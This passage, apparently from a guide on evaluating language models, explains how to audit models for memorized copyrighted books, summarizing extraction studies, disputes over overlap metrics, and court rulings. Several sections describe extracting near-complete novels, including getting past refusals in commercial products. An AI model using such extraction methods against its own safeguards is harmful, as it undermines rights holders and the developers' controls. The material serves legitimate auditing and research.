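4. Write new questions of the same kind. Check that they are equally difficult, for instance with people or with models older than the benchmark.
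5. Compare the result with a different benchmark for the same skill, on which the model scores well above chance.
6. If the answer matters enough to justify the cost, fine-tune models with and without the suspected duplicates. Include a third model trained on similar problems that duplicate nothing in the test.

An outsider can start at step 4 and, if the service provides token probabilities, add the item-order test. If the model can search the web while taking the benchmark, the tester must also stop it from looking up the answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the benchmark and had another model review the transcripts for answers that came from such sites.

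The developer can then report what each check found. With invented figures, a properly limited claim might read:

"We searched the data from all training stages for 13-word sequences from the 500 test questions and removed every document that matched. The same search found 98% of the exact copies we had planted, but only 7% of the reworded ones. The model scored 74% on the original questions and 71% on 500 new ones of similar difficulty, a difference of 3 points (95% confidence interval −2.5 to 8.5). This is evidence against a large gain from memorized answers. We did not test how much training on similar problems contributed to both scores."

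## Auditing a model for copied copyrighted text

A copyright owner who suspects that a model has copied a book may want to know whether the weights contain the book, whether the product will show the book's text to users, or whether that text is legally a copy. People often try to answer all three with one measurement. They ask the product ordinary questions, compare its answers with the book, and report that few n-grams match.

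### What ordinary outputs can settle

A low overlap rate in ordinary outputs is evidence that users will rarely see copied text. Suppose a publisher collects 1,000 typical conversations about a novel and finds no answer that contains a run of 50 words from it. By the 3/p rule, the publisher can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such conversations contain one. But if users have a million of these conversations a year, up to 3,000 could still include a copied passage of that length.

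The same rate is weak evidence about whether the weights contain copied text. Ordinary users seldom type the opening of a passage, which is the kind of prompt most likely to make the model produce the rest, and the product may block answers that match the passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a copy inside a model may also matter under US copyright law even if nobody has a practical way to extract it.

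A low overlap rate doesn't settle whether a model's output infringes copyright either. Copyright can cover a close imitation that shares few n-grams with the original, and it doesn't cover everything an overlap search finds.

### Testing one book at a time

In lawsuits, authors tend to describe language models as giant copying machines, while developers say the weights hold only statistical correlations. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the rest, which included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

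Earlier studies mostly sampled passages from a whole corpus and reported an average extraction rate. A copyright claim concerns a particular work, so the researchers went through each book from beginning to end:

1. Take the first 100 tokens and use probabilistic extraction to find p for a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.
2. Move 10 characters forward and repeat until the end of the book.
3. Choose a threshold τ and find every character that lies in at least one suffix with p ≥ τ.

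The share of such characters is the book's extraction coverage:

coverage(τ) = characters in at least one suffix with p ≥ τ / all characters in the book

*The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages. Each suffix is roughly 200 characters long, so each character appears in about 20 suffixes and has that many chances to be counted. The passages overlap because a model may complete a sentence from one starting point but not from another.

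| Model | Book | Coverage at τ = 1% | At τ = 10% | At τ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
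| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3, which contains both novels, so a book's presence in the training data is a poor predictor of how much of it a model can reproduce. At τ = 0.1%, the lowest threshold the researchers used, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was about 96% for *Harry Potter* but below 2% for most of the 200 books. The researchers concluded that most of the models do not memorize most of the books.

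A model with a low average memorization rate across a corpus may still have memorized some books in full. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. If a model had memorized 1,000 of 200,000 equally long books completely and nothing from the others, its average rate would be 0.5%. If a developer quoted that average in a lawsuit over one of the 1,000 books, the figure would be correct for the corpus but badly misleading about the book.

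The finding that most books are not memorized also depends on the test. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The 0.1% threshold is also very cautious. For a novel published after the model's training, no suffix reached a trillionth of that threshold, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Cooper and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound. Later work used matched controls to justify much lower thresholds and found evidence of memorization for about two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*.

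A model can also learn matching text from a source other than the book. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, reproduced text in four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The matching text consisted of famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. An auditor should exclude such passages before reporting how much of Coates's own writing a model has memorized.

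### Recovering a whole novel

The sliding-window test prompts the model with prefixes from throughout the book, so running it requires a copy. High coverage therefore does not mean that someone without the book could extract it from the model.

Cooper and colleagues tried to recover *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B with the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time and fed the output back as the next prompt. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, where their program inserted the next chapter heading. They supplied no other text from the book.

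The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page novel. Its similarity to the original was 0.992 out of 1 on a measure based on matching runs of words. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitalization and the marks for italics, but the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Beam search makes no random choices, so the same settings should produce the same copy again.

The researchers chose this book because the model had memorized it so thoroughly, and they describe the result as an extreme case. But it shows how little an ordinary sample can reveal. The same model could answer a question about Harry's school friends without a single long match to the novel's text, and an auditor who saw only such answers would have no sign that the whole novel was recoverable.

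### What commercial products reveal

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial products in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from each book and compared the generated text with the rest of the book. To avoid counting coincidental matches, they joined matching runs only across small gaps and discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

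| Product | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Each row comes from a single run, and the settings differed between products, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused plain requests, so their results show what a determined person could extract, not what ordinary users saw. All four developers have since released newer models.

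The researchers tried 13 books. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of each of four books, but most experiments recovered 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained, and none of the models could continue its opening.

A small percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% of *Harry Potter* was about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* was about 3,700. An auditor should therefore report word counts and the longest passage along with the percentage.

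Refusals and filters can hide what a model has memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues caution that it may still have memorized the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to an explanation of Google's safeguards against reciting copyrighted material. An empty answer shares no n-grams with any book, so an auditor who scores it as zero overlap may be counting a blocked copy as no copying. Auditors should therefore report refused and blocked answers separately from overlap scores.

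### A dispute over five-word runs

Overlap counts can also make memorization look more extensive than it is. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026; not the Liu team that retrained models on filtered data) fine-tuned three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, to expand plot summaries into full prose. It then tested them on 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data and reported that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books.

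The researchers divided each test book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, and GPT-4o summarized each excerpt at about half its length. The fine-tuned model generated 100 expansions of each summary. The researchers searched the outputs for runs of five or more words that also occurred anywhere in the book, and removed five-word runs already in the prompt. Their coverage score is the share of the book's words that fall in at least one remaining match.

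In a September 2026 reply, Cooper objects to the coverage score but accepts the longest matches as real. Some single outputs contained hundreds of consecutive words from a book, up to about 460, which neither chance nor a summary could plausibly explain.

A five-word match is far shorter than the usual minimum of about 37 words for a claim of extraction. The software also split "don't" into two words, so some matches were even shorter. A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, which contain about 100 times as much text as the book. By the 3/p rule, a phrase with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any one output has a 95% chance of appearing in at least one of them. The score then counts every place in the book where the phrase occurs. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output shared a run of more than 20 words with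 the excerpt it was based on.

A summary in the prompt gives the model names, events and their order. In an invented example from Cooper, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam, and their decision to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the book. The model could have written this sentence without having seen the book, but the match remains in the score because no five of those words are consecutive in the summary.

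The researchers did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. As a control, they fine-tuned the models on artificial stories instead of real books, and described the result as "near-zero extraction". But GPT-4o's coverage of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4% in that test. Cooper points out that the same score cannot count as close to zero in a control and as evidence that a model has memorized a fifth of a book in the main experiment.

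Cooper also noted that the paper did not report how long the matches were. A later version reports this by assigning each covered word to the longest matching run that contains it. It gives separate figures for models fine-tuned on the same author's books and models fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami.

| | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors | Fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
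|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 48.5% | 35.2% |
| Covered words in runs of 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| In runs of 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| In runs of 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| In runs of 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

For most books, the table supports the conclusion that the coverage comes from short, generic matches, since at least three-quarters of the covered words are in runs of fewer than ten. Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence against this, but multiplying it by 48.5% suggests that runs of 50 words or more cover only about 3% of an average book in the first column. In the second column, they cover less than 1%. Some books are exceptions. Runs of 50 words or more from GPT-4o cover 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, so the claim that the model memorized most of that book does not depend on short matches.

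The later version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. When the researchers compared each book with outputs based on summaries of unrelated books, average coverage was 11.1%, well below the main results, so common phrases alone do not explain those results. But a summary of an unrelated book could not have supplied the names and events of the book under test, so the comparison does not address the objection about prompts. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4%, even with summaries of the right books. The two averages cover different sets of books and models, but the difference is a reason to suspect that fine-tuning on novels makes a model use more phrases that are common in fiction.

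To test for leaks, the researchers measured how much each summary shared with its excerpt. On average, a summary contained 57% of the excerpt's proper nouns. These measures barely correlated with the length of the longest match, with every coefficient between −0.09 and 0.09. This is good evidence that leaks did not produce the longest matches, a point Cooper had already accepted, but the correlations do not cover the five-word runs that make up most of the score. The researchers' best evidence against leaks is that 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book from the one summarized.

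The long matches therefore show memorization, but the coverage score does not measure how much of a book a model has memorized. The score can overstate memorization, whereas a search for 13-grams understates it when it misses a lightly edited copy.

The paper also contains an example of the other error. Liu and colleagues searched two large web corpora for the 50 longest matches from each book to find out whether the models could have learned the books from web pages. An exact search failed to find about 90% of the matches longer than 150 words, but a search that ignored capitals and punctuation failed to find only about 13%. Most of the passages that seemed to be missing were in the web data with different capitals or punctuation.

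Comparing versions of one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, is more useful to an auditor. The base version reached 92.0% coverage and produced runs of up to 2,680 words. Coverage fell to 10.5–24.5% in the chat version, but fine-tuning on Murakami's novels raised it to 49.7–80.3%. Short matches inflate all these scores, but the change is large enough to suggest that chat training mostly suppressed the memorized text without removing it.

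### Copied plots and characters

A model can also follow a book's plot in new words. Ahmed and colleagues noticed this in GPT-4.1's continuation of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, which scored exactly 0% on their measure. In the novel, a shadow emerges "from the dark of the wood", tall, gaunt and pale. GPT-4.1 wrote that "A shadow emerged from the trees, tall and gaunt", then described Ser Waymar fighting the Others while Will watches.

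The two shadow sentences share a five-word run, "a shadow emerged from the". The coverage score in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* would count those five words as memorized, while the 100-word minimum would exclude them. The resemblance is in the characters and the sequence of events, which neither method measures.

Ahmed and colleagues saw similar borrowing in all four products, but they examined only a few samples and warn against drawing strong conclusions. *CopyBench*, a 2024 benchmark by Chen, Asai and colleagues, measures literal and non-literal copying separately, so that a low score for one is not taken as evidence of a low score for the other.

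Similar plots are harder to interpret than long matching passages. The prompt may have supplied the plot. When Liu and colleagues gave the ordinary version of GPT-4o a summary of the opening of *Coraline*, its story included Miss Spink, Miss Forcible, their Highland terriers and a mouse circus, but all of these were in the summary. The model may also have learned the plot from other people's writing about the book. An auditor should therefore use prompts that leave out the characters and events she is looking for. She also needs to know how often readers see such resemblances between a model's stories and novels that were not in its training data.

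### Why the law neither requires nor accepts a simple match

US copyright law protects an author's expression, which includes more than the exact words. Otherwise, anyone could avoid infringement by changing a word in every sentence. A new work can infringe if it is substantially similar to protected parts of an earlier one. A close, scene-by-scene paraphrase of a novel could therefore infringe even if it shared no 8-gram with the original.

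Copyright law does not protect facts or ideas, however original or hard-won. Anyone may write about an orphan who discovers that he is a wizard and goes to a school for magic. The more closely a story follows Rowling's particular characters, scenes and dialogue, the more likely a court is to find that it copies her expression. There is no fixed number of shared details or words at which this happens.

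High overlap can be lawful. Two of the four books that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost completely, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain in the United States. Reproducing them is strong evidence of memorization, but it does not infringe copyright in the original text there.

A developer may also have a defence, such as fair use in the United States. Fair use depends partly on how the output affects the market for the original, including whether it could replace it. Cooper argues that the fragments behind a high coverage score could not replace a book, because someone would need the book to identify them and put them in order. By Cooper's estimate, the GPT-4o part of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. A nearly complete copy from a short prompt, like the one from Llama 3.1 70B, is a more plausible substitute, although pirating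 the book would be easier.

### How courts have treated memorization

Courts have disagreed about whether a trained model can itself be a copy, and they have had different evidence before them.

In 2025, US courts found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training on books can be fair use, with limits. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both courts noted that the plaintiffs had not presented convincing evidence that the models could output copies of their books. Low overlap in outputs can therefore help a developer in court, but neither ruling shows that the models had not memorized the books.

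Experiments by Cooper and colleagues suggest that the answer would differ between the authors in *Kadrey*. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but had memorized much of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The researchers argue that this variation makes class actions, which combine many authors' claims, a poor fit for disputes over memorization. They also think the case against a developer is stronger if simple prompts produce the copy than if a plaintiff's lawyer needed thousands of attempts.

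In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a 2025 German case about song lyrics, the Munich Regional Court found that both the memorized text in a model and the text it outputs can be infringing copies. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

In July 2026, the same court ruled against the music generator Suno in another case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, the court treated memorization in the model as reproduction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some of the original but still reproduces it. The ruling forbids outputs that closely imitate six well-known songs, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*.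 Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must also pay damages.

The High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a 2025 case about an image generator. It found that "Stable Diffusion does not itself store the data on which it was trained", and that the model was therefore not an infringing copy. Liu and colleagues argue that the court might have decided differently if it had seen evidence that the weights retained copies. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

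An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable if Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such opinions often influence the court but do not bind it.

The value of a low overlap rate as evidence therefore depends on the legal claim and the country. It is useful against a claim that a product regularly gives users copies, but it is a weak defence under the Munich court's reasoning, which treats the memorized work in the model as itself a copy.

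### An audit sequence

An auditor can start with the outputs that users see and then test the model more directly:

1. **Define the work and the claim.** Obtain the relevant editions, and mark quotations, public-domain text and standard notices so that they do not count as the author's expression. Decide whether the claim concerns the weights, the outputs or both.
2. **Sample ordinary use.** Collect typical prompts and record refused and blocked answers separately. Search the rest for long passages, allowing small gaps and differences in spelling or punctuation. Report the longest passage, the number of copied words and the number of conversations tested.
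3. **Test the model without its filters.** Ask the developer for access to the model and its token probabilities. Score every passage of the book, including with longer prefixes, and report coverage at several thresholds.
4. **Run the same test on an unseen book.** Choose a recent one by the same author if possible, and do not report short matches as memorization unless they are clearly more common in the book under test.
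5. **Try to recover a long passage from a short opening.** Record how many attempts this took, how much of the book the prompts contained and what it cost. These details affect who is responsible for the copy and whether it could replace the original.
6. **Compare plots and characters.** Use prompts that do not supply them, and have readers judge the outputs without knowing which ones come from the control book.
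7. **Give lawyers the passages as well as the scores.** They need to see what the model took in order to separate protected expression from facts, ideas and stock phrases, and to apply the law of each country where the developer offers the model.
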